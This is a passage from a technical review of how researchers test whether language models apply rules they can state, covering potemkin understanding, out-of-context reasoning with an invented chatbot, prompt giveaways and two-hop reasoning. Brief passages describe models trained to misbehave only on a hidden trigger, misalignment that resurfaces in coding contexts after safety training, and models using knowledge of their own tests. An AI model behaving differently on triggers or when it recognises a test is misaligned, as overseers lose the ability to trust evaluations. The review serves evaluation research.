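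Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One model had to write a line making it obvious that a Reddit poster was not showing naive cynicism, the habit of assuming other people act from selfish motives. The poster was complaining about her boyfriend's rant over an actress, and the model suggested "Maybe he's just having a bad day, and it's not that deep." Psychologists had to mark this right or wrong, and they could reasonably disagree. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed. Disputed labels matter less in game theory, where a program can check a payoff table, and the models still failed fairly often there.

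A more basic problem is that the study has too few incorrect definitions to test whether a correct definition *predicts* correct use. That test would compare use after correct definitions with use after incorrect ones, and only 13 of the 224 definitions were incorrect. In generation, for example, each model made one attempt per concept, so a 40% failure rate over the 211 correct definitions is about 84 failures. The failure rate over all 224 attempts would be 43% if the models also failed the other 13, and 38% if they succeeded at all 13. Either way, the overall rate is close to the 40% rate after correct definitions. The study shows that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use, but not how much it improves the odds.

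### Letting a model mark its own work

The same paper describes two tests that need no human labels. In the simpler one, a model writes an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then classifies its own text in a separate conversation. The score is again twice the mismatch rate. It averaged 0.22 over nine models, which is a mismatch rate of 11%. The mismatch rate was 32% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini.

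Mancoridis and colleagues take these mismatches as evidence that models hold conflicting notions of a concept. That may be right for GPT-4o, but it poorly explains DeepSeek-R1, which agreed with itself 98% of the time but got 52% of its edits wrong. The model may have consistently misunderstood the concept, or the editing may have been too hard for it.

The other test starts from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answers a question correctly, it writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error, since a model might otherwise score well by accepting every answer. The same model then grades the answers in fresh prompts. The test counts a potemkin whenever the model rejects an answer that was supposed to be correct or accepts one that was supposed to contain an error. The reported rate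 is 0.62, which is twice the share of mismatched answers (31%).

The researchers call this a lower bound, since mistakes that the model makes and then approves go uncounted. When the model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood the concept either when answering or when grading. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then rejected that answer when grading it.

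This argument holds only if every mismatch is a misunderstanding of the concept, but some will be slips in arithmetic. Under the grading prompt, the model should accept only answers that are completely correct, including their reasoning, so a strict grader could reject a good answer over a detail. A model might also try to plant an error and fail, then rightly accept the answer as correct, and the researchers would still count a mismatch. The 31% is a lower bound on how often something went wrong between answering and grading. The doubled figure isn't a lower bound on the share of anything, because the argument applies to mismatches that actually occurred.

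### Counting what a model states and doesn't do

As with newly trained rules, separate average scores for defining concepts and using them can't show whether a model correctly uses the same concepts it defines correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues avoided this problem by counting failures only on concepts the model had defined correctly.

Let *s* be the share of items that the model states correctly and *a* the share that it carries out correctly. Items that the model both states and carries out add equally to *s* and *a*, so they cancel when we subtract:

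$$s - a = P(\text{stated, not done}) - P(\text{done, not stated})$$

The left side is the average gap. The first term on the right is the item-level gap, which measures how often a model breaks a rule it can state. The average gap understates the item-level gap whenever a model also gets some items right without stating the rule.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) uses problems based on Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competition, in which rival firms choose a location and a price, and customers weigh the price against the distance. In one problem, a café owner sees only her own location, price and share of customers over six days, and has to work out her rival's location and price. On three problems of this kind, another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each response identified the right principle and whether the response applied it correctly.

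Singh tested GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning model GPT-5-mini with plain prompts and with four added procedures. In the separation procedure, the model writes down general principles, derives predictions from them, and then answers. Under this procedure, GPT-5-mini identified the principle in 25.9% of responses and carried it out in 25.9%, and Singh writes that the gap "drops to zero". But the paper's results table lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition.

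Both figures can be right if the table reports the item-level gap. Singh doesn't define the term, but this reading fits every condition for both models, and simple subtraction doesn't. With plain prompts, for instance, GPT-5-mini's rates were 37.0% and 18.5%, which differ by 18.5 points, but the table gives a gap of 29.6%. Each percentage comes from 27 responses, so we can recover the counts for GPT-5-mini:

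| Procedure | Stated | Done | Stated, not done | Done, not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Commit to principles first | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Check answers for contradictions | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Separation | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Argue against own answer | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Under separation, the model failed to carry out four of the seven principles it stated. The averages hide these failures because four other responses were marked as done without the principle. The procedure may still have helped, since the model failed to carry out eight of ten with the plain prompt. But the difference comes from a handful of responses, and the 27 responses are nine attempts at each of only three problems. The contradiction check has the smallest item-level gap, mainly because the model stated so few principles there. It failed to carry out two of the four it did state.

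GPT-4.1-mini had a much clearer gap between stating a principle and applying it. It stated the right principle in about a quarter to a third of its responses under most procedures, but applied one correctly only once in 135 attempts. In all of these conditions, though, GPT-5.2 graded both from the same response. Any principle the tested model had already written down was in its context window while it worked out the rest, so it can't have failed every time because it didn't recall the principle.

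### Failing with the rule in view

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already found models that couldn't apply rules they had written. They gave GPT-4 a few inputs with their outputs and asked it for a rule that connected them. A separate program tested the rule and reported where it failed, and GPT-4 then revised the rule. The gap between writing a rule and applying it was widest in MiniSCAN, a task in which the inputs are commands in made-up words, the outputs are sequences of colour names, and the rule is a small grammar.

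A parser, a program that applies grammars mechanically, solved 85% of the tasks using GPT-4's grammars, but GPT-4 solved none of them using the same grammars. Qiu and colleagues put the rule in the prompt and told GPT-4 to produce the output from it, so GPT-4 didn't have to remember the rule. Asking it to think step by step made no real difference.

The scoring exaggerates that contrast, because a task counts as solved only if all ten of its test items are right. The parser got 93.3% of individual items right and GPT-4 got 67.6%. If GPT-4's mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all ten items right on about 2% of tasks. The gap was also far narrower on a set of puzzles about lists of numbers, where GPT-4 got 65.8% of items right with its own rules and a Python program built from them got 71.2%. The researchers say they wouldn't expect a language model to match a symbolic program,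 but they still find gaps as large as the one in MiniSCAN puzzling.

Models newer than GPT-4 also misapply rules that are in the prompt. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 96 invented scenarios. Each scenario requires five of the 200 rules in the prompt. The rules average about 70 words and often include exceptions or conflicts. For example, a refund policy might bar returns of opened goods unless they are defective. A model has to select the relevant rules, apply them and cite them, but it doesn't need to remember them from training.

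The best average score was GPT-5.5's 53.83 out of 100, on scenarios whose rules came from a single source. Many answers missed a relevant rule, but 291 of the 1,056 cited all five, and 65.6% of those still contained an error in applying a cited rule. Some of these errors may be citations of an extra, irrelevant rule, because the scoring covers every rule a model cites. Yu and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so these scores probably understate what the models can do. Another model graded the answers, though its scores for GPT-5.5 correlated fairly well with a human's, at about 0.8.

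Models still struggled when they didn't have to search for the relevant rules. The researchers gave three models only the rules they needed, and one of them, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 40.5, up from 25.4 with all 200 rules in the prompt. The length of the reasoning mattered more. The average score across all models fell from 68.1 on scenarios whose longest chain of dependent steps had two links to 31.2 on those with four.

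If models misapply rules they can read, then a model that defines a Nash equilibrium but fails to construct one may be using its definition and making a mistake in the construction. One way to test this would be to include the definition in the prompts for the classification, generation and editing tasks. The psychologists who labelled the Reddit posts saw the definition of each bias below the post in their survey, but the question that Mancoridis and colleagues quote from the models' classification prompt gives only the concept's name.

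## How can a test prompt give the rule away?

An application test works only if the model has to get the rule from its training. A prompt spoils the test if it contains a *giveaway*, which is wording that states or hints at what the rule requires. For example, if the prompt for a Pangolin test mentions German, the model might reply in German even without the finetuning.

A rule like Pangolin's has a condition and a requirement. The condition is that Pangolin is the one replying, and the requirement is to reply in German. The test prompt has to meet the condition without hinting at the requirement.

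An experimenter can also remove too much from the prompt. If the prompt is only "What's the weather like today?", a finetuned model is correct to reply in English rather than German, because the description was about Pangolin and the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor its maker.

Prompts without a cue are still useful for checking that the behaviour doesn't turn up everywhere. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports such a check on models trained to misbehave only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The researchers tested each model under six system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message), only one of which contained the trigger. With ordinary training, misbehaviour was only weakly tied to the trigger. Similarly, a 60% rate of German replies as Pangolin would mean little if the model also replied in German 55% of the time when the prompt didn't mention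 Pangolin.

### A ladder of prompts

The five prompts below give the model less and less help. The last one assumes that another finetuning document names an invented person, Mira Holt, as the founder of Latent AI.

| What the prompt contains | Example | What a German reply would show |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | "Pangolin answers in German. Reply as Pangolin: what's the weather like today?" | The model can follow the rule when it reads it |
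| A hint | "Reply as Pangolin to a visitor in Berlin: what's the weather like today?" | Very little, since Berlin alone might prompt the German |
| The chatbot's name | "Reply as Pangolin: what's the weather like today?" | The name is enough to bring out the behaviour |
| The maker's name | "Reply as Latent's AI: what's the weather like today?" | The model combined two facts from training |
| A description of the maker | "Reply as the AI from Mira Holt's company: what's the weather like today?" | The model combined three facts from training |

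The last two readings assume that the model doesn't also reply in German as other companies' chatbots.

Berglund and colleagues used a version of the first prompt as a comparison. They showed the model examples of other instructions with correct replies, then gave it a question and the instruction to answer in German. Across their tasks, models consistently did better with this kind of prompt than when they had to rely on finetuning.

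The chatbot's name is a fair cue, since the rule is about Pangolin, but it is also a strong one. The name appears in both the prompt and the description, so it can make the right training text easy to recall. Berglund and colleagues make the same point about safety tests. If a prompt were labeled as an alignment test with examples from a particular paper, a model could use the citation to recall that paper. Real tests rarely include such labels. A model might also have learned only to associate "Pangolin" with "German", and ruling that out requires changing the training data as well as the prompt.

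### Naming only the maker

In Experiment 1c, Berglund and colleagues replaced the chatbot's name in the test prompt with an alias, so the prompt shared no keywords with the document that described the task. Each chatbot had two aliases. Pangolin, for example, was the assistant released by Latent and also the assistant with a 64k context window. For each chatbot, the finetuning data included 200 documents that linked its name to its aliases without mentioning its task.

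The model did get some help in training, because the data for the three extra chatbots outside the test included demonstrations with every step from alias to reply written out. In one, the assistant works out that Reshape's memory-efficient model must be Barracuda and that Barracuda speaks French, so it should reply in French.

LLaMA-13B had the best average score over the seven tasks, at 9%. The same base model had scored 23% in the comparable experiment that used the chatbots' names. But GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the test questions with one prompt format, which gave the question in quotation marks after the word "Input" and then the alias with a colon.

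Berglund and colleagues count the German replies as out-of-context reasoning and say that nothing else can explain them. The prompt contained neither "Pangolin" nor "German", and models rarely answer English questions in German on their own. The low average is consistent with this, because success at one task in seven raises the average only a little.

The German replies are good evidence that the descriptions influenced the models, but weaker evidence that the models connected Latent with Pangolin. In the format that produced the German replies, scores on the other six tasks were essentially zero. A model that had started answering in German whichever company the prompt named would produce the same pattern. Such a habit is less likely because GPT-3-175B almost never replied in German in an earlier test where the prompt called it Pangolin, but that test used another format. Giving the same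 questions to the other companies' chatbots and counting the German replies would settle it.

A low score on this rung is also hard to interpret, because models generally have difficulty combining two facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models fail two-hop questions even though they know both facts. In some of these studies, the model retrieves the linking fact (here, that the chatbot is Pangolin), but the later layers often don't use it. Putting the facts in the prompt may not help small models much. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a question with three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. None of the models tested, which had at most 8 billion parameters, reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The best scored about 50%, and most of its advantage over guessing disappeared when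 the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

### Facts that a model can reach only with a cue

A model can also fail because it has learned to recall a fact only from a particular kind of cue. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in very small models they trained from scratch on artificial data.

Their data described 256 subjects, each with eight types of attribute. If the subjects were landmarks, the types might include country and year of construction. Each training text was about one subject and had 80 filler tokens between the subject and each attribute. The statistical pattern of the filler depended on the type of attribute that followed, so it indicated which fact about the subject came next, as a phrase like "is located in" would.

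The models learned to recall the facts in texts of this kind. The researchers then removed the filler and listed only pairs. For example, "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," should continue with "Greece". The models had to work out from the earlier pairs that the list was about countries, and their accuracy was close to zero.

Next, the researchers finetuned the models on lists of this kind for only half the subjects. The models could then complete lists for the other half too. The finetuning had not taught the models those subjects' attributes, so they must have stored the attributes during the original training but been unable to retrieve them from a bare list.

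A simplified model explains how this can happen. Two of its components vote on each possible answer *v*. One supports every attribute of the right type, and the other opposes every attribute that doesn't belong to the subject. For the Parthenon, the total is

$$\text{score}(v) = \mathbf{1}[v \text{ is a country}] + \mathbf{1}[v \text{ is a fact about the Parthenon}] - 1$$

where each bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Greece scores 1. Italy scores 0, and so does the year the Parthenon was built. Before finetuning, the first term depends on an explicit cue for "country". Afterwards, the other countries in the list can trigger it. The stored facts about the Parthenon stay the same, and Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one or two training steps are enough to make the switch.

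The missing cue may not explain all of the initial failure, because the bare lists also had an unfamiliar layout, with many subjects in one text and nothing between a subject and its attribute. The models were also far smaller than any released model.

Even so, the experiment suggests a follow-up for a model that replies in German as Pangolin but not as Latent's AI. The experimenter could train it to respond to the names of some chatbots' makers and test it on the others. Experiment 1c already did this with its three extra chatbots, but three may be too few. In the artificial data, accuracy on the untrained half kept rising as the researchers finetuned on more subjects.

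### Giveaways elsewhere in the prompt

The answer options can give the rule away. Suppose a question in English asks whether Pangolin would say "It's sunny" or "Es ist sonnig". A model that has never heard of Pangolin might choose the German because there seems to be no other reason to include it. Adding French and Spanish options would help, but the model would still only have to recognise the right behaviour, whereas the application test is supposed to make the model produce it.

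Worked examples are an even bigger risk, because a model that sees two German replies from Pangolin can continue in German just by imitating them. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests whether models can work out rules in text games. Some models did fairly well at the games but scored close to zero on identifying the rule. On one task, success rose and then fell as the prompt revealed more evidence for the rule. The researchers attribute this to copying, because the early examples sometimes contained the target item and there were few items to choose from.

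If a test needs worked examples, the experimenter can make them point to a different answer from the trained rule. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses this design to find out whether models follow a made-up rule in the prompt or a real-world one. If *N*ᴿ answers fit the real rule and *N*ᶜ fit the rule in the examples, the main score is

$$\text{Reality Rate} = \frac{N_R}{N_R + N_C}$$

For Pangolin, the examples could show another chatbot replying in French, so that the language of the reply reveals which source the model used. But the score leaves out answers that fit neither rule. A model that gave three German replies, one French reply and 96 English ones would score 75%, so the experimenter should also report the English replies.

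System prompts are easy to overlook because experimenters often reuse a standard one. When Imran and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's service required a system prompt, and they used "You are a helpful, harmless, and honest assistant". This did not give away the rules for their three chatbots, but it would have supplied nearly the whole reply in a test of Quokka, whose fixed sentence uses the same three adjectives.

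Some questions presuppose the rule. A model asked "Which foreign language does Pangolin use?" can infer that Pangolin doesn't use English, and German is a natural guess. Imran and colleagues asked their models, "What is your name and how do you behave?" This wording implies that the model has a name and a characteristic behaviour, which may be one reason GPT-4o so often called itself Pangolin without any evidence.

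The task's input can also narrow down the possible rules. Raccoon receives a single adjective, and there are only a few obvious things to do with one, such as defining it or giving its opposite. When Berglund and colleagues repeated their main experiment with tasks from a public collection, they first removed those whose inputs contained information about the task description.

A format copied from training causes a different problem. It may contain no hint about German, but it can trigger a memorised text or a behaviour that the model shows only in formats like those it was trained on. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on a GPT-4.1 model that had learned to misbehave and was then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest replies. It gave no misaligned answers in a standard evaluation but gave many when the system prompt was about coding, because this resembled its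 earlier training. Testing only in the training format would therefore exaggerate how widely a model follows a rule, while testing only in new formats could miss the behaviour. The experimenter should test in both and report the results separately.

### Reasoning as a self-made hint

A model can give the rule away itself by stating it in its chain of thought. Even reasoning that never states the answer can work as a hint. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models simple factual questions with reasoning switched on and off. They took the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written in its reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and pasted the rest into the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, which they measured by whether at least one of up to 100 attempts was correct. In one case, the model could name the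 tenth king of Nepal once it had a list of the first nine.

But reasoning can also help without providing any hint. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy on single attempts was 26.2% on one set of questions, up from 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on another, up from 45.7%. They think the model uses the extra tokens for further computation. So if a model follows Pangolin's rule only with reasoning on, it hasn't necessarily written the rule down first. Also running the test with meaningless filler would help separate the two explanations.

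Reasoning may matter even more for invented rules than for ordinary facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that, among facts Gemini 3 Pro had already stored, reasoning improved recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. A rule that exists only in one finetuning set is presumably harder to recall than most facts.

Whether to forbid reasoning depends on the claim being tested. An experimenter has to forbid it to show that a description changed behaviour directly, without the model stating the rule first. Berglund and colleagues also had a safety reason for forbidding it. If models could use what they know about their tests only by writing it out, people could read the reasoning and intervene. For claims about how a released model will behave, it makes more sense to report results with and without reasoning, because many people use these models with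 reasoning on. Some models, such as Olmo 3 7B Think, always reason, so they can be tested only with reasoning on.

A model may still reason in its reply when reasoning is switched off. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out intermediate steps in 64 of 7,800 replies with reasoning off. The researchers checked and found that leaving those replies out barely changed the results. Conversely, Claude Haiku 5.5 often skipped its reasoning at the low-effort setting. Experimenters should therefore sort replies by what the model wrote rather than by the reasoning setting.

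### Auditing a prompt

The first check is to count the words that the prompt shares with the training texts. Let *W*(*x*) be the distinctive words in the prompt, *W*(*d*) those in the description of the rule, and *W*(*l*) those in the document that links the chatbot to its maker. A prompt that names only the maker should satisfy

$$W(x) \cap W(d) = \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad W(x) \cap W(l) \neq \varnothing$$

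Under the first part, the prompt shares no distinctive words with the description, and under the second, it shares at least one with the linking document. The second part gives the model a starting point. Imran and colleagues argue that this kind of reasoning needs a keyword in the question that also appears in the first relevant training text. If the prompt gives the chatbot's name, the name should be the only word the prompt shares with the description. Words in every chatbot's description, such as "AI assistant", don't matter because they don't point to any particular rule.

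Counting shared words won't catch hints that work through meaning. "Berlin" has no words in common with "answers in German", but it could easily change the reply. The next step is to run the same prompts on a model that never saw the rule. If that model replies in German more often when the prompt includes "Berlin" than when it doesn't, mentioning the city gives the rule away. The same test works for answer options and leading questions.

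Testing the prompt on a model without the finetuning won't reveal a giveaway that depends on the finetuning, such as a format copied from the finetuning data. To find one, the experimenter can give the finetuned model the prompt without the question and let it continue freely. Berglund and colleagues used one format that began "You are Pangolin, responding to a user in training", which matched demonstrations in which the assistant states its rule before replying. If the model writes that it speaks German after seeing only this opening, the prompt is testing whether the model can recall the rule and then follow it once it is written down.

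The experimenter should also check whether the model recites the rule in its replies to the full prompt. Berglund and colleagues read ten replies per task for each format that wasn't meant to encourage reasoning, and found no recitals. But ten is a small sample for any one task, since a model that recited its rule in a fifth of its replies would still produce ten without a recital about 11% of the time. It's better to search all the replies for the rule's keywords, read the ones that match, and score them separately from the replies that go straight to the answer. However, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that the reasoning that helps a model remember something need not be logical or even make sense to a person, so a keyword search can miss some of the hints a model writes for itself.

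## How are memorised answers and surface patterns ruled out?

Even when the prompt contains no giveaway, a model can answer correctly without using the rule, because the training text may have taught it a shortcut. For example, a model that combines two stored facts answers "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" by going from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. But articles about the song often mention Ono, so a model could have learned to produce her name whenever "Imagine" and "spouse" appear together. She is also one of the best-known spouses of any musician, so a model might guess her for almost any song. The training text may also include a quiz page with the whole question and its answer.

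Tests of invented rules have the same weaknesses. If a finetuning document mentions Latent, Pangolin's maker, a few words away from "German", the model might answer as "Latent's AI" in German because of that pairing, without ever connecting Latent with Pangolin. If five of the seven chatbots in the data spoke German, German would be the best guess for any of them. And if the data included a transcript of Latent's AI replying in German, the model could copy it.

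Researchers have mostly studied these shortcuts with two-hop questions. Such questions are a reasonable stand-in for applying a rule, since to act on a stored rule a model must combine it with something else, such as the fact that it is now replying as Pangolin.

### Filters for questions about the real world

The most direct way to rule out memorised answers is to search the training text and drop any question whose first entity (*Imagine*) and answer (Yoko Ono) appear in the same document. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports from earlier work that memorised answers can explain most, but not all, of the two-hop success of models that answer without a chain of thought. It adds that filtering a whole pretraining corpus is too difficult to allow strong conclusions.

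Searching for two names is also imprecise. It drops a question if both names appear in the same document, even a hundred pages apart, and it misses a page that says "Lennon's widow" without naming Ono.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a filter that doesn't need the training text. They built 82,020 two-hop questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then gave each model two incomplete versions of every question. One leaves out the subject ("The spouse of the performer is"), which catches a model that names a famous spouse whatever the song. The other leaves out the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"), which catches a model that links the song directly to Yoko Ono. They dropped a question for any model that still gave the right answer to either version.

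The filter removed between 10% and 14% of the questions, depending on the model. These percentages are out of all questions, including those the model couldn't answer in any form, which pass the filter automatically. The share of *correct* answers that the filter removed would be more useful, and could be much higher.

The deletion filter also keeps some questions it should remove and removes some it should keep. It checks only the model's top answer, so a question survives if the damaged version makes Ono the second most likely reply, even though the shortcut may then be the main reason the model answers the full question correctly. It also fails to detect when a model has memorised the complete question. A model might treat "the spouse of Imagine" as a clumsy way of asking about the performer's spouse and work out the answer from two facts, in which case the filter removes a question that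 the model answered by reasoning. Since each model ends up with its own set of questions, scores for different models aren't strictly comparable.

Neither filter directly limits how often the same answer comes up. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* did this for a set of real-world questions taken from Wikidata. For every pair of relations, such as "performer" followed by "spouse", the researchers made sure that no answer accounted for more than a fifth of the questions. If *N* is the number of questions for relations *r*₁ and *r*₂, and *N*ₐ is the number whose answer is *a*, the condition is

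$$\max_a \frac{N_a(r_1, r_2)}{N(r_1, r_2)} \le 0.2$$

They also required at least ten different answers for each pair of relations and removed questions whose answer is named in the question, such as "Who is the spouse of John Lennon's spouse?"

A model that ignores the subject and gives the most common answer can score only about 20% on such a set. The researchers tested networks that pass their input through the same layers twice. These scored 62% and 66% on the hardest questions, where neither fact had been part of any two-hop question in training, so giving the most common answer can't explain their scores. A subtler shortcut may remain, because the researchers built the set around 100 well-connected people. If a question asks for the citizenship of someone's father, the person's own citizenship will usually be the right answer, and the cap doesn't prevent a model from using it. Deleting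 the first relation, as Biran and colleagues did, would detect this shortcut.

### Looking for the link inside the model

If a model goes from *Imagine* to Ono through Lennon, Lennon should show up in its internal computation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tracked this in a small network trained from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. The network learned to answer its training questions fairly quickly. After 3,000 training steps, the final answer was becoming likely inside the network before the linking entity had clearly formed, which the researchers take as a sign of memorised answers. By 100,000 steps, the linking entity came first, and the network had started to answer combinations it had never seen.

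The evidence from released models is less clear. Biran and colleagues copied the model's internal state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" into a second prompt that asks for a description of what the state represents. If the model then described Lennon, they counted the first step as solved. By this test, LLaMA 2 13B solved the first step in 49% of the questions it answered correctly and 48% of those it got wrong. Detecting the first step is therefore little evidence that the model used it to answer. Failing to detect it isn't decisive either, since the method may miss a step the model did solve.

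A model can also use reasoning and memory together. Balesni and colleagues cite a study that found circuits that combine two facts alongside circuits that take a shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A particular answer from such a model may therefore come partly from reasoning and partly from memory.

### Facts that no earlier text contains

Balesni and colleagues avoided the filtering problem by inventing 693 triples of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on questions and answers about the separate facts, with 30 wordings of each. For 450 of the triples, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the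 models could learn what such questions require. They used the other 243 triples for testing.

The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy on the test triples was no better than chance.

The researchers also checked for faint traces of success that accuracy would miss, by measuring the loss on the right answers and on the same answers shuffled among the questions. Let *q*ᵢ be the *i*th of *n* questions, *a*ᵢ its answer and *π* a random shuffle:

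$$L_{\text{true}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q_i), \qquad L_{\text{shuffled}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_{\pi(i)} \mid q_i)$$

A model that has learned only which cities are common answers will do equally well on the original and shuffled answers, because shuffling doesn't change how often each city appears. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training for the two models where the researchers could measure them. This comparison takes little compute and would work just as well for Pangolin and the other chatbots.

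Storing the facts in the wrong order doesn't seem to explain the model's failure. The model can't use Hay's birthplace if the layer that looks it up comes before the layer that works out that Russ's spouse is Hay. But if facts landed in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. The researchers also trained the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and accuracy stayed at chance.

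Another possibility is that the models saw too few worked combinations. The small network in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* was trained on 7.2 two-hop questions for every fact available for combining, and the paper cites earlier work in which networks generalised only above a ratio of about 5.4. In the Russ and Hay data the ratio was one half, even counting only the triples that had a worked two-hop question. Balesni and colleagues mention this as a limitation and note that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text has a high enough ratio.

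The result changed when one of the two facts came from pretraining. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that invented people each had a favourite programming language, among other things, and then asked about real properties of those languages, such as the year of release. Without written reasoning, its accuracy averaged roughly 20% across 63 kinds of question. The model gave the real-world facts correctly only about 65% of the time, so 20% is roughly a third of what it could have achieved.

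Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts cannot produce above-chance results in this setup. That seems right for most of the questions, but an invented name can hint at the answer. One example in the paper is Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who was born in Finland and has a very common Finnish surname, Virtanen. A model that had never seen the training fact might guess Finland from the name and answer a question about the country correctly. Asking the model the same questions before finetuning would show how much the names help.

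Models also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. The researchers count this as combining facts, but they suggest that the models may have learned to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ" because the two words kept appearing together. If so, this is the shortcut that searching the training text is meant to remove. In the Pangolin test, "Latent makes Pangolin" and "Pangolin answers in German" therefore have to be in separate documents.

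### How current models do

The models in those 2024 experiments are now old. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested 15 models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, and reports the most detail on three families of large models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron. With reasoning switched off, these three correctly answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions about real-world facts, although they knew every fact needed. They got at most 12% right when questions needed four or more facts.

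The three models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. The researchers gave each chain of facts invented names and hid it among 16 decoy chains with the same relations. The models combined up to three facts correctly at least 94% of the time. With six facts, Kimi got 29% right and the other two scored at chance. *Physics of Language Models* tested much smaller models, which remained unreliable with two facts in the prompt across all the wordings, answer formats and network designs it tried.

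So the large models' main difficulty on short chains is combining facts from memory. This makes it less likely that a model will silently apply a rule from its training, though there is a fair chance it will if the rule needs only one extra fact.

Some of the 37% to 64% could still come from shortcuts, because the two ends of a short chain of real facts often appear in the same texts. The ends of a four-fact chain rarely do, so accuracy might drop at four partly because the model loses that shortcut. In the same study, when the chains in the prompt used real names, accuracy at six facts was between 36% and 71%, well above the figures for invented names. Real names let the model legitimately use what it remembers about each step, but they also let it guess which answer goes with the subject.

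### False links and the sham rule

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that shortcuts and rule learning, which the filters so far treat as different, can come from the same process. They finetuned five models on facts about invented people. The training data included where everyone lived and, for a fifth of them, which language they spoke. Parisians spoke French, for example. The models then had to predict the language of the others.

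In four further versions, the researchers replaced the real connection with a made-up one. One version kept cities and languages but mismatched them, so that Parisians might speak Japanese. The others tied countries to codes, professions to colours, and sports to music.

To score the models, Huang and colleagues ranked ten candidate answers (the five possible facts and the five possible consequences) by the probability the model gave each one. The table shows the average rank of the right answer, where 0 is the top.

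| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A model that ordered the ten candidates at random would average 4.5. One that had learned only that the answer should be a colour, without knowing which, would rank the five colours first and average 2. By that standard, some of the made-up links were barely learned. OLMo, for example, averaged 1.84 for professions and colours. But half of the 20 made-up results are below 1, which shows that models often learned the specific link.

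A small example shows why meaning may not matter much to this kind of learning. Take two invented people, Anna and Raul. Training says that both live in Paris and that Anna speaks French, but doesn't mention Raul's language. Write a 1 for each stated connection and *x* for the blank:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are Anna and Raul, and the columns are "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". Huang and colleagues prove that, in a very simple network, training favours solutions with a small *nuclear norm*, a quantity that tends to be low when a few patterns can account for the whole table. For this table, its square is

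$$\lVert M \rVert_*^2 = 3 + x^2 + 2\,\lvert x - 1 \rvert$$

which is 5 when *x* is 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 when *x* is 1. Training of this kind therefore fills the blank with a 1, and Raul speaks French. The calculation is exactly the same if the second column is "codes in Java". The real networks are far more complicated than this, but the experiments suggest that something similar happens in them.

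Huang and colleagues call the made-up inferences hallucinations, which is a little harsh. Every Parisian whose programming language appeared in the training data coded in Java, and a person given the same data might well expect Raul to do so too. But the result does show that a model can pass an application test by extending a pairing it was trained on, even when the consequence doesn't follow from anything it knows about the world.

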